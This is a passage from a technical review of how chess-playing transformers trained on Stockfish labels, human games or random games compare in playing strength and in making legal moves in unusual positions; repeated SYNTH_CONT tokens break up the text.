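The claim that the largest model plays at grandmaster level comes from its Lichess blitz rating of 2895. That rating is based on 174 games against humans, and the model's rating against bots is almost 600 points lower. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because humans resign lost games that the model might fail to win, bots punish its occasional blunders more reliably, and ratings in the two groups of players aren't comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such models because nobody has tested them at classical time controls.

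Stockfish also helped the model finish some won games. Once several moves score close to 100%, the model's scores don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, and it may drift between plans. So if its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. This help probably affects the playing rating less than the model's own move evaluations do.

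### Which target works best?

Ruoss and colleagues compared the targets using a 9-million-parameter model and 1 million games. The Elo figures below are relative to the best-move model, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Target | Training records | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 1,606 million | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
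| State value | 55 million | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 55 million | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When all three models learned from the same games, the action-value model performed clearly best. It also had far more training records, because each position supplies one state value and about 29 action values. When every model trained on 40 million records, its lead over the state-value model disappeared.

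The same number of records can cover different numbers of positions. The paper doesn't say how the records were selected, but if the 40 million action values covered every legal move in each position, they came from only about 1.4 million positions, compared with 40 million for the state values. In that case, a full set of action values for one position would be about as useful for training as a single state value for each of 29 positions.

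The best-move model stayed about 250 points behind in both comparisons. Its label contains less information, since it records that d4e5 is the best move but not whether f1b5 is almost as good or a blunder. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over Stockfish's moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this.

The ranking can change with less data. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 7-million-parameter GPT-2 models on the same three targets, using Lichess positions labelled by Stockfish 16. With 100,000 games, the action-value model reached an Elo of 1521 in their tournament, the best-move model 1467 and the state-value model 1078. The action-value model again had about 29 times as many records as the other two, so only those two are comparable.

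The state-value model's weakness may come from having to evaluate the position after every legal move, including terrible ones. Its training positions come from moves that people played, so few resemble the one after f1a6. An action-value model learns about that blunder from the familiar position before it. More data might reduce this disadvantage, which would fit the better result of Ruoss and colleagues' state-value model with 40 million records.

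Ye and colleagues also extended the label beyond Stockfish's best move to include the next few moves and the boards between them. Their model used diffusion, a method that starts with a masked answer and fills it in over several passes. Trained on 10,000 games, it chose Stockfish's move 41.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the ordinary best-move model. When the label left out the boards, the diffusion model's figure fell to 15.1%.

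Predicting the boards seems to force the model to represent what each move does. An ordinary transformer gained much less from adding the boards, going from 26.6% with future moves alone to 27.4% with both. The benefit therefore depends on the training method as well as the label.

### Better labels and repeated positions

Giving Stockfish more time per evaluation hardly improved the models trained on its labels. Ruoss and colleagues made versions of their 1-million-game dataset with 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per evaluation, and the resulting models solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles, respectively. With 9 million parameters, the models may have been too small to benefit from the longer evaluations.

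The choice of positions had a much larger effect. In another test, the labels stayed the same, but each position appeared in the training data as often as it had occurred in the original games, so common openings were repeated many times. Puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, and agreement with Stockfish's best move fell from 63.0% to 48.2%.

This drop is surprisingly large. Removing duplicates left 55 million positions. If these games were about as long as the Lichess games in Balogh and Jelasity's set, 1 million of them would contain roughly 70 million positions, so only about a fifth would have been repeats. The direction of the result is plausible, but a second experiment is needed to confirm its size.

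### Bad moves have labels, illegal moves don't

Action values add the bad moves that strong games leave out, without changing the positions. Every legal move gets a value, and most of the values in the dataset are low because most legal moves aren't good. The labels cover the whole range of legal moves, as random games do, but they also include Stockfish's evaluation of each move.

Ruoss and colleagues let two of their models choose among all 1,968 moves that can occur in chess, without a program to remove the moves that were illegal in a given position. They tested the models on 1,000 positions from each source.

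| Legal top choices | Opening positions | Puzzles | Ordinary test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value model | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Best-move model | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

In ordinary positions, the action-value model picks a legal move less often than random guessing would. About 30 of the 1,968 moves are legal in a typical position, so a random guess would be legal roughly 1.5% of the time. The training data includes no values for illegal moves, so the model's values for the other 1,900 or so are arbitrary, and some will almost always be higher than the value of the best legal move.

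The model could hardly evaluate a position without representing some information about which captures are possible, so these figures don't show that it has learned nothing about how the pieces move. But nothing in its training teaches it to give illegal moves low values. The best-move model is trained on only one legal move per position, yet it still learns to choose legal moves because training lowers the probability of every other move.

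A legal-move rate of 99.5% also does not make a model sound. These models are not directly comparable with Balogh and Jelasity's, because one group starts from a board and the other from a list of moves.

### Best moves as text

In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ChessLLM, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on pairs of positions and best moves, both written as text. They first trained it on online games that Stockfish had annotated. On new positions of the same kind, 99.1% of its moves were legal after 0.5 billion tokens of training, and 40.1% matched Stockfish's choice after 2.75 billion.

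Full games were harder for ChessLLM. With one attempt per move, it produced a legal move more than 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, it would have only a 1.5% chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. In the rating matches, it could therefore make up to ten attempts per move, and the program played the first legal one.

Zhang and colleagues report a rating of 1788 from matches against weakened versions of Stockfish, but their results suggest a lower rating. The last column shows the rating that the usual Elo formula gives for each score, using the middle of the opponent's rating range.

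| Stockfish level | Its rating | ChessLLM's wins, draws and losses | Reported rating | Rating from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1350–1440 | 61, 10, 29 | 1632 | about 1510 |
| 1 | 1450–1560 | 56, 7, 37 | 1753 | about 1570 |
| 2 | 1570–1720 | 30, 1, 69 | 1788 | about 1500 |

The reported rating goes up even in the match that ChessLLM clearly lost. The rating is updated after each game, so the result depends on the starting value and the order of the games. A rating between 1500 and 1600 fits the scores better.

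Adding "long-round" data, which pairs endgame positions from games Stockfish played against itself with its best moves, raised the reported rating by 350 points. The labels were already Stockfish's moves before the addition, so the clearest change was in the positions, which now covered the late stages that a model needs in order to finish a game. Zhang and colleagues, however, present the gain as evidence that data quality matters.

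The quality of the labels is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent search settings. One part gives depths of 12 to 50 for the online games and 50 to 200 for the endgames, with a limit of two seconds. Another gives a depth of 1 and a limit of 0.1 seconds for the training data. The 350-point gain is therefore stronger evidence that wider coverage helps than that better labels do.

### Labels from a search

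Later models often learn from a more detailed label than a single best move. Leela Chess Zero's search visits moves that look promising more often, and each move's share of the visits becomes its target. If a search gave d4e5 400 of its 600 visits and f1b5 another 150, the targets would be 0.67 and 0.25. These targets show that f1b5 is a serious alternative, which a best-move label would leave out.

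Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network on such labels. It reached 2374 Elo while running only once to choose each move. Ruoss and colleagues' largest model, which runs once per legal move, reached 2299. Monroe's network solved slightly fewer puzzles, 93.5% against 94.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Monroe's network also had a design better suited to chess and its positions came from Leela's own games.

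Miłosz and colleagues started from a released Leela network and trained it further through self-play without search. In 71% of the puzzles the original network had failed, the correct move was its second choice. After further training, the network solved many of these puzzles, but it solved no puzzle in which the original had given the correct move a probability below about 5%. A label that gives good alternatives some probability can therefore be useful in later training, even when it doesn't rank the best move first.

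Their experiments also show why it is risky to compare labels by puzzle scores. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains in tactics but lost about 260 Elo in actual play. Similarly, in Ye and colleagues' results with 10,000 games, the state-value model solved three times as many puzzles as the best-move model but had a slightly lower Elo.

Interpretability research on models trained with engine labels also has to distinguish between the types of label. Lomasov and colleagues probed a model from the family that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's values. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examine Leela networks, which learned from searches in self-play games. Miłosz and colleagues report that the middle layers of a Leela network often find the winning move in a puzzle, and the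 last layer then replaces it with a safer one. A probe of the last layer alone could therefore miss the winning move.

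## How do models trained on engine data cope with positions that good play rarely reaches?

Nobody has published a direct test of how models trained on the move lists of engine games handle unusual positions. Balogh and Jelasity began some of their test games with random moves, but only against human-trained models. The other evidence comes from Karvonen's human-trained models, a model trained on engine-annotated positions, a small model trained on single positions from Stockfish's games, and human-trained models whose training data contained no checks. Most of these models still make many legal moves in unusual positions but play much worse, and an opponent that searches for moves that provoke illegal replies gets them more often.

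### Random openings against a human-trained model

In a follow-up to their main tests, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the usual ten-move openings with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, counting both players' moves. None of these sequences occur in the training set. All five opponents then played on from the resulting positions. The table gives the share of games in which the human-trained model failed, for the version with the next-token objective and no attached probe.

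| Opponent | Opening from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random mover | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Least-likely mover | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board-state oracle | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Preferred-move opponent | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

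Balogh and Jelasity think the model had looked sound because it rarely left familiar positions. A model trained on good games gives most of its probability to a few good moves, which tend to lead to positions like those in its training games. The model fails in the unfamiliar positions that follow a random opening, which suggests to them that it hasn't learned the rules in a general form.

This is plausible, but a random opening changes more than how familiar the positions are. After 60 opening moves, a game has only 90 moves left before move 150, compared with 140 in the original test. Many of the study's models become unreliable after move 150. The shorter distance to that point probably explains some of the random mover's extra success, because its games don't have to end early. Random moves also draw the kings into the open, so the model may face more checks and pins, which might make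 any model fail more often.

The random-trained model is a rough baseline for how hard such positions are. Its usual warm-up sequences are random openings, yet it loses to the illegal-move oracle in 97.2% of games and to the random mover in 67.3%. Even after 60 random moves, the human-trained model loses to both opponents less often than that. Unfamiliar openings remove much, but not all, of its lead over the random-trained model.

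### What should happen to the engine-trained model?

If Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is right, the engine-trained model's performance should drop about as much as the human-trained model's. Its predictions are nearly as concentrated, so its own moves should also keep it in positions like those in its training data unless the game starts with a random opening. If the cause is instead a shortage of training positions, the engine-trained model's performance should drop more, because it was trained on 44% fewer moves. If the cause is the 150-move limit, 60 opening moves from ordinary games should lower performance as much as 60 random ones. If random positions are simply harder, the random-trained model should also fail more often as its openings get longer, at least against weaker opponents, since the stronger ones already beat it nearly every time.

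The random-mover games in Karvonen's Stockfish collection make any result difficult to interpret. Stockfish played White, so the random mover presumably played Black. These games contain many positions that sensible players never reach, which should help the model find legal moves after a random opening. But the model also learns from them that a Black player who opens at random continues to play at random. The model plays Black in the attacks, so after a random opening it may spread its probability over all the legal moves, making its first choice almost arbitrary. It would then win more slowly, if at all, and have more chances to fail.

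One way to separate these effects would be to randomise the opening moves of one side at a time and let the engine choose the other side's. Only the openings with a random Black would resemble any of the training games, so if the engine-trained model copes much better with those, the random-mover games are probably responsible. This test could use the published models without new training. At the oracle's pace of about 29 seconds per game, 3,000 games would take about a day on one processor. Retraining without the random-mover games would give a clearer answer but take more computation.

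### Lost knowledge or imitation of weak players?

A model may play badly in a strange position because it lacks the ability to play it well, or because it correctly predicts that players who reach such positions will play badly. Karvonen found evidence for the second explanation in his models trained on human games.

He had each model play 5,000 games against Stockfish 16 at its weakest level from the normal starting position, and another 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. If a game was still going after 90 turns, Stockfish evaluated the position, and a lead of more than one pawn counted as a win. Draws counted as half a win.

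| Model | Normal start | 20 random moves | 20 random moves, with skill vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

When Karvonen matched two weak levels of Stockfish against each other, starting with 20 random moves made no difference, so the drop isn't a general effect of random openings. A random position can favour either side, which should pull scores towards 50%, but the 16-layer model's score fell far below 50%.

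The last column shows the effect of changing the model's activations. Karvonen recorded the average activations during 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one:

$$v = \bar{A}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{A}_{\text{weak}}$$

The result, *v*, is the *skill vector*, a list of 512 numbers for each layer. He added a small multiple of it to several of the model's layers (layers 11 to 15 in the 16-layer model) at every step of the game.

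By the Elo formula, starting games with 20 random moves lowered the 16-layer model's rating by about 420 points and the 8-layer model's by about 290. The skill vector restored slightly more than half of each loss, about 230 and 155 points respectively. From the normal starting position, it raised the 16-layer model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so it doesn't help equally from every position.

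The vector is the same in every position, so it can't contain information about any particular one. The network must already have contained whatever the model needed to regain those 230 points. Next-token training discourages the model from using that knowledge, because the best prediction after 20 senseless moves is that the players are weak and will keep playing weakly.

Karvonen checked this with his skill probe, which classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. This is weaker support than it appears, because the probe's only two classes are low-skill and high-skill human players, with none for random moves.

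If the skill vector does what Karvonen thinks it does, imitation accounts for at least about half of the lost strength. Subtracting the vector lowered the 16-layer model's score after a random opening even further, to 5.9%, which fits his interpretation. The rest of the loss could come from missing knowledge, or from imitation that the vector is too crude to undo.

These figures measure playing strength. Imitation of weak players is a less natural explanation for illegal moves, since those players' recorded moves are legal. It could still contribute, because weaker play makes games longer and because weak players are harder to predict, so a model that imitates them may spread its probability over more moves. Adding the skill vector during the illegal-move oracle's attacks would show how much imitation matters.

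Imitation might explain the one improvement in Balogh and Jelasity's table. Against the preferred-move opponent, the human-trained model failed less often after 20 random moves than after an ordinary opening. Most of its failures after ordinary openings were false endings, possibly copied from players who resigned. If weak players resign less readily, a model imitating them would predict fewer endings. This is a guess, but counting the false endings after random openings would be an easy way to check it.

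An engine-trained model could learn the same habit for Black, the only side whose strength varies in the Stockfish games.

### Is the Stockfish-trained model stronger?

A reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* asked whether the model Karvonen trained only on Stockfish games was less robust to unusual inputs. Karvonen replied that it led by 100 to 200 Elo points in his tests, which corresponds to an expected score of 64% to 76% against the weaker opponent.

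Besides the choice of Stockfish as the opponent, he cautioned that the random-mover games had probably made this model more robust. He said he hadn't studied the models' abilities deeply enough to answer more fully.

Training time could also explain the difference between the datasets. The post reports that one model reached a rating of 1300 after a day of training and 1500 after a few more days, a gain as large as that difference, and Karvonen doesn't say whether the models he compared had trained for equally long. His remark is a reason to expect that Stockfish games teach strong play at least as well as Lichess games, but it doesn't show how models trained on them handle unusual positions.

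### Strange positions for a model trained on Stockfish's labels

There is much better evidence for engine-annotated positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a 270-million-parameter model that used the design and data of Ruoss and colleagues, with Stockfish's best move as the label. Its training set excluded about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions, those where a side had more pieces of one type than normal, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen only after a pawn promotes.

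They then tested the model on the kinds of position they had removed, and on several others that a normal game can't reach. One set comes from Chess960 (Fischer Random chess), which shuffles the pieces on the back rank but keeps the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. Another set drops those two restrictions. In the most extreme set, White has 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a king. Each set has about 1,000 positions. The model chose one move in each position, and no program filtered out illegal moves.

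| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Starting positions with any shuffle | 97.0% | 22.8% |
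| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model usually handles a third queen correctly although it has never seen three together, so it hasn't just memorised which moves go with which boards. The researchers call this compositional generalisation, meaning that the model can apply familiar rules, such as how a queen moves, to new combinations of pieces.

The model made illegal moves in 4 of the 1,000 unusual puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to attack. There were 342 puzzles with a pinned piece. In one case the illegal move would have been checkmate had it been legal.

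Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret than legality. A puzzle usually has one good move, but a starting position has many, so a low match rate there doesn't necessarily mean bad play. The study therefore also reports how often the model's move is among Stockfish's top ten, which is 88.8% for Chess960 starting positions. That figure means little because there are so few moves to choose from. A shuffled starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and the researchers note that neither Stockfish nor the model advances a pawn by a single square, which leaves 12. Choosing randomly among those would land in the top ten 83% of the time. The match rate with Stockfish's first choice is more informative, since the model reaches about 23%, compared with 8% for random choice.

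For the knights and rooks, a 2% match may exaggerate the problem, because White is so far ahead that many moves must win.

Full games show more clearly where playing strength drops. The researchers ran a tournament between the model and Stockfish's five weakest levels, with 100 games for each pair. In standard chess, the model came third of six, between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960, it came fifth, between levels 0 and 1. Its Elo rating relative to each of the five levels was about 220 to 250 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Yet 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 were legal, compared with 99.9% in standard chess. Stockfish at full strength had played the first ten turns of each Chess960 game, so the model didn't have to play the opening from the shuffled starting position.

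On Lichess, the model's rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that people, like the model, lose strength in Chess960 because they depend on familiar openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any position. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so they don't show that the model plays both games equally well.

The model did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black must capture them all. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it finished last, behind all five levels of a Stockfish version adapted to such variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but 76 is the total for both colours in its table of results.)

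So the model's ability to follow the rules carries over to unusual positions far better than its ability to choose good moves. It isn't clear how much of this is due to Stockfish's labels, because the study didn't train a model on the same positions with the human moves as labels. Those positions came from the games of ordinary Lichess players, which include many blunders and messy positions that an engine playing itself would avoid. The model is also given the board, so it can't fail by losing track of the pieces, as a model given only the moves can.

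### A small set of positions from Stockfish's games

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three copies of KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network that reads a position as text and predicts the best move. One copy learned from Lichess puzzles, another from games that full-strength Stockfish 18 played against weakened versions of itself, and the third from both. Tang tested them on 300 new puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves, which contain 600 positions. Such positions usually follow a serious mistake.

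| Training positions | Number | Best move found | Legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Stockfish games | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |

The model trained on Stockfish games fails badly, but it had about 1/244 as many positions to learn from (54,681) and repeated them far more often. Training ran for 25 billion characters. If each record takes about 75 characters, the model went through its data about 6,000 times, compared with about 500 for the puzzle model. With that much repetition, a network can memorise the answers and learn few general rules.

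The 1,050 games used no opening book, and Tang puts the overlap in positions between games at about 9%. The test also favored the puzzle model because it consisted of puzzle positions, and Tang didn't run the reverse test on positions from ordinary games.

Tang concludes that the distribution of training positions is a dominant factor in whether a model makes legal moves. His experiment can't support this, because the training sets differ in size as well as in kind. A third set of 54,681 puzzles would have separated the two effects. He is more careful about puzzle-solving, saying only that the skill may not come easily from game positions and that his result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' ChessLLM, which was trained on much more data.

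The combined model doesn't help either. The Stockfish positions make up 0.4% of its training set, and its lead of 2.9 percentage points over the puzzle model is within the margin of error.

### Can a larger model make up for a missing kind of position?

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models of four sizes on Lichess games in which neither king is ever in check. About 9% of games between players rated at least 1500 met this condition. They then gave each model the moves of 1,704 unseen games up to the first check and measured how much probability it put on legal replies.

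For comparison, they trained some models on all games, and others on all games but with every reply to a check excluded from the training loss. The replies remained in the input for this last group, but the models were not trained to predict them.

| Parameters | Games without checks | All games, replies to checks not trained | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 45.3% | 42.6% | 84.7% |
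| 24 million | 47.7% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| 64 million | 50.7% | 44.7% | 90.8% |
| 163 million | 51.8% | 43.5% | 90.3% |

Making the models larger hardly narrows the gap between training without checks and training on all games. The largest model has 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the gap only shrinks from 39.4 to 38.5 percentage points. The missing replies seem to be the cause, since the models in the middle column trained on ordinary games and did no better. However, the amount of data didn't grow with model size. The models trained on games without checks each processed 600 million moves, except the largest, which processed 450 million. A larger model with much more data might do better. There was also only one training run per size.

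The models are also more capable than the probability they put on legal moves suggests. Marosi and Antal took positions with at least two legal replies and compared the legal move each model ranked highest with the move the player had chosen. The two matched in 65% to 68% of cases for models whose training data contained no checks, and in 68% to 71% for the fully trained ones. A random choice among the legal moves would match 29% of the time.

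Another test used pairs of boards on which the same piece could make the same two moves. Only one of the moves answered the check, and it was a different one on each board. A model that ignored the board would always prefer the same move, so it could never be right on both. The smallest model without checks was right on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for the fully trained models. Scale does help here, narrowing the gap from 29 to 19 percentage points.

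A model can learn this much because players avoid exposing their kings even when they aren't in check. They don't move their kings onto attacked squares or move pinned pieces, and these habits carry over. But the model doesn't learn that answering a check takes priority over everything else. The 64-million-parameter model trained on all games except for the replies to checks put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if not for the check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model.

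This is probably close to what happens when the illegal-move oracle finds a rare check. The model still ranks the legal replies sensibly, but it gives a higher probability to an illegal move that would normally be good.

A small amount of the right data repairs the gap, but only for the kind of position it covers. Marosi and Antal gave the smallest model without checks 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check, which no piece can block. The probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90% for new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. A separate run with 3,072 forced blocks raised the figure for blocks to about 90% and left the one for knight checks roughly unchanged.

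The same amount of mixed data improved results on both knight checks (to 86%) and forced blocks (to about 62%). A training set for rare positions therefore also needs variety among those positions.

Rare examples are less effective when scattered throughout training. Marosi and Antal trained 64-million-parameter models on all games but included only some of the replies to checks in the loss. With 10% of the replies, the odds of a legal reply over one that leaves the king in danger were about a quarter of the fully trained model's, and with 1% they were about an eighth. If Karvonen's random-mover games work the same way, a small percentage of them would help an engine-trained model somewhat in strange positions, but much less than a large share would.

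## Do these results favour quality or diversity in training data?

The results don't consistently favour either quality or diversity. Varied positions help a model follow the rules in unusual play, and accurate judgements help it choose good moves. But the amount of data explains much of the difference between models, and games from a varied group of weak players can train a model that outplays all of them. No study of chess move lists has changed quality and diversity separately, so some of the best evidence comes from Othello, Go, street maps and invented facts.

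### How could one measure quality and diversity?

Quality can mean the strength of the moves or the accuracy of the labels. One way to measure a move's strength is to subtract its action value *Q* from that of the best move available:

$$\text{loss}(s,a) = \max_{b} Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)$$

With the invented action values used earlier (63% for d4e5, 55% for f1b5 and 32% for f1a6), these moves lose 0, 8 and 31 percentage points. The average loss per move measures the quality of a set of games. A label is accurate if it agrees with the result of a much longer search. The moves and labels in one dataset can differ in quality. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' dataset pairs positions from ordinary players' games with Stockfish's labels.

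Diversity can mean the number of distinct positions, the variety of moves in one position, or the variety of players. For the variety of moves, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use normalised entropy (they are a different team from the one behind ChessLLM). If *f*(*y*|*x*) is the share of games in which the player chose move *y* in position *x*, and |*Y*| is the number of legal moves, then

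$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_{y} f(y|x)\,\log_2 f(y|x)}{\log_2 |Y|}$$

The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all the legal moves are played equally often. If there are 36 legal moves and the players split evenly between two of them, it is about 0.19.

This measure needs positions that many players have reached, but after about move 16 most positions occur only once. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each of their datasets and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. That left about 3,000 positions per dataset, from the opening, the early middlegame and the endgame.

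Engine games can rank highest in quality and lowest in diversity, most clearly when Stockfish repeats one excellent game against itself.

| | Strength of the moves | Effective choices per move | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | Very low | 35 | One random program |
| Stockfish repeating one game | Very high | 1 | One engine |
| Karvonen's Stockfish games | Very high for White, mixed for Black | 5.8 | One engine at many settings, plus a random program |
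| Lichess games | Average rating about 1690 | 4.8 | A very large number of people |

Karvonen's engine games therefore look slightly more varied than human games if you count choices per move, but far less varied if you count players. The 5.8 and 4.8 are upper limits. The number of distinct positions would probably be the most useful comparison for learning the rules, but nobody has published it.

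### Does diversity teach the rules?

A model can only learn a rule from positions where the rule makes a difference, and random games include legal moves that strong players avoid. After training on games without checks, Marosi and Antal's models put about half of their probability on illegal replies to checks.

The best-known evidence for diversity comes from the tests that Vafa and colleagues ran on Li and colleagues' two Othello models. The compression test, described earlier, uses two openings that lead to the same board. The distinction test uses two different boards and continuations that are legal on only one of them. Recall is the share of those continuations that the model accepts on the board where they are legal and rejects on the other.

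They also made the models take detours. During a game, each of a model's moves has some chance of being replaced with a random legal one, and the model has to continue from there.

| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 1% chance of a detour per move | 66% | 99% |
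| Valid games, 10% chance | 5% | 97% |
| Valid games, 50% chance | 1% | 99% |

The compression and distinction tests are somewhat unfair to the championship model because their 1% probability threshold penalises models of strong play, as explained earlier. The compression test also used boards from random games. The detour results are harder to attribute to the test's design, since that test uses no threshold and the model only has to produce one legal move at a time.

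The two Othello models were trained on very different amounts of data, so their results can't show that diversity was the cause. A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues is more helpful. They trained models on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as "north" and "east". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks.

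| Training routes | Tokens | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The second row has 14 times as much data as the first, but the scores hardly change. The third has less than 3 times as much data as the second, yet recall rises from 0.24 to 1.00, and both models have 1.5 billion parameters. More routes of the same narrow kind didn't teach these models the map. Random walks taught them much more of it, though the random-walk model still failed the compression test half the time.

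These findings led Balogh and Jelasity to include random games in their chess study, but they found the opposite. They had enough human games to match the number of random ones. Their test has one player always make the least likely move, an idea taken from a harsher kind of detour in Vafa and colleagues' study. In Othello, with a 10% chance of such a detour, the model trained on championship games completed 1% of games validly and the random-trained model 99%. In chess, where White played the least likely move every time, the random-trained model failed in 51.6% of games, compared with about 7% for the human-trained model.

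Part of that gap comes from long games, but the random-trained model still made an illegal move in 25.6% of games, far above 7%. So a large supply of human games can produce a model that copes with at least some detours better than a random-trained one.

The comparison is less favourable to human games when the training sets are the same size. The table below gives failures per 1,000 moves against the random mover for models trained on 500,000 games each. Each rate is Balogh and Jelasity's failure rate divided by their average game length.

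| | Random-trained | Human-trained |
|---|---|---|
| All failures, next-token objective | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Illegal moves only, next-token objective | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| Illegal moves only, legal-move objective | 9.5 | 20.0 |

The random-trained model makes fewer illegal moves than the other next-token model, even though probes read the board less accurately from its last layer. This is true even when the opponent isn't the random mover, whose moves lead to positions like those it was trained on. Against the preferred-move opponent, which plays the moves the model predicts, the random-trained model makes 6.0 illegal moves per 1,000 and the other next-token model makes 9.9.

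That lead disappears with the largest datasets. The human-trained model then makes fewer illegal moves against the preferred-move opponent, and the two models are about equal against the random mover. Variety seems to help most when data is scarce, at least in chess. In Othello, Yuan and Søgaard found the opposite with 20,000 games of each kind, so even this conclusion is uncertain.

### Does quality teach what matters for play?

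Random games contain plenty of evidence about the rules but almost none about good play, and most of a network's training on them goes to positions that no sensible player would reach. Strong games concentrate on the positions and moves that decide real games, and accurate labels show how good those moves are. In chess, the best evidence that quality matters is the strength of Ruoss and colleagues' largest model. That strength must have come largely from Stockfish's evaluations, since the positions came from ordinary people's games.

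In the same study, however, longer searches hardly improved the models, while repeated positions made them much worse. So once the labels were decent, variety in the positions mattered more than better labels.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat a professional player in 2015, gives evidence for both quality and diversity. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain that it combined a search with two kinds of neural network, a *policy network* that proposes moves and a *value network* that estimates who will win from a position. They first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, then improved a copy of it through games against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

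AlphaGo played better when its value network was trained on the improved policy's games than on those of the weaker, human-trained policy. But the human-trained policy worked better for proposing moves during the search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose among a range of promising moves, while the improved policy concentrates on a single best one. A search can reject a bad suggestion, but it may never examine a good move if the policy network gives it a very low probability.

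### How AlphaGo's training data combined the two

The value network's training data is an early example of deliberately mixing diversity with quality. Silver and colleagues first trained the network to predict the winner from each of 29.4 million positions, using whole human games, about 160,000 of them, from the KGS server. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones.

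The network had memorised the game results. Each game gives about 184 positions, which differ from one to the next by a single stone and all have the game's final result as their label. A network that recognises the game can predict the result without evaluating the position. In effect, the 29.4 million positions had only 160,000 independent labels.

They then generated over 30 million new games and took one position from each. For every game, a program picked a number *U* between 1 and 450 and built the game as follows:

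1. The human-trained policy network played the first *U* − 1 moves.
2. A program played one move at random from the legal ones.
3. The stronger, self-trained policy network played both sides to the end.

The program kept only the position right after the random move, labelled with the result. With this data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions.

The number of positions was almost the same as before, so this comparison controls for one kind of quantity, but each position now had its own result. The two test errors aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from human games and the other from self-play, and people may lose from winning positions more often. The gap between training and test errors is better evidence of memorisation, and it shrank from 0.18 to less than 0.01.

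Silver and colleagues used human-like moves and one random move for variety, and strong play for the label. They don't report a version without the random move, but most of the improvement probably came from using separate games.

A chess model trained on engine data could benefit from games made this way, but not if it learns to predict the next token in move lists. It would then learn to predict the random move too, and a record of the whole game would again contain many nearly identical positions.

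### Can weak players train a strong model?

Zhang and colleagues found that a model that imitates players rated below 1000 can, under certain conditions, play above 1000, so the quality of the training games doesn't always limit how well the model plays. They argue that averaging over many players cancels out mistakes that the players make independently.

Suppose *k* players each choose a move *y* in position *x* with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A model trained on all their games with the next-token objective ideally learns the average:

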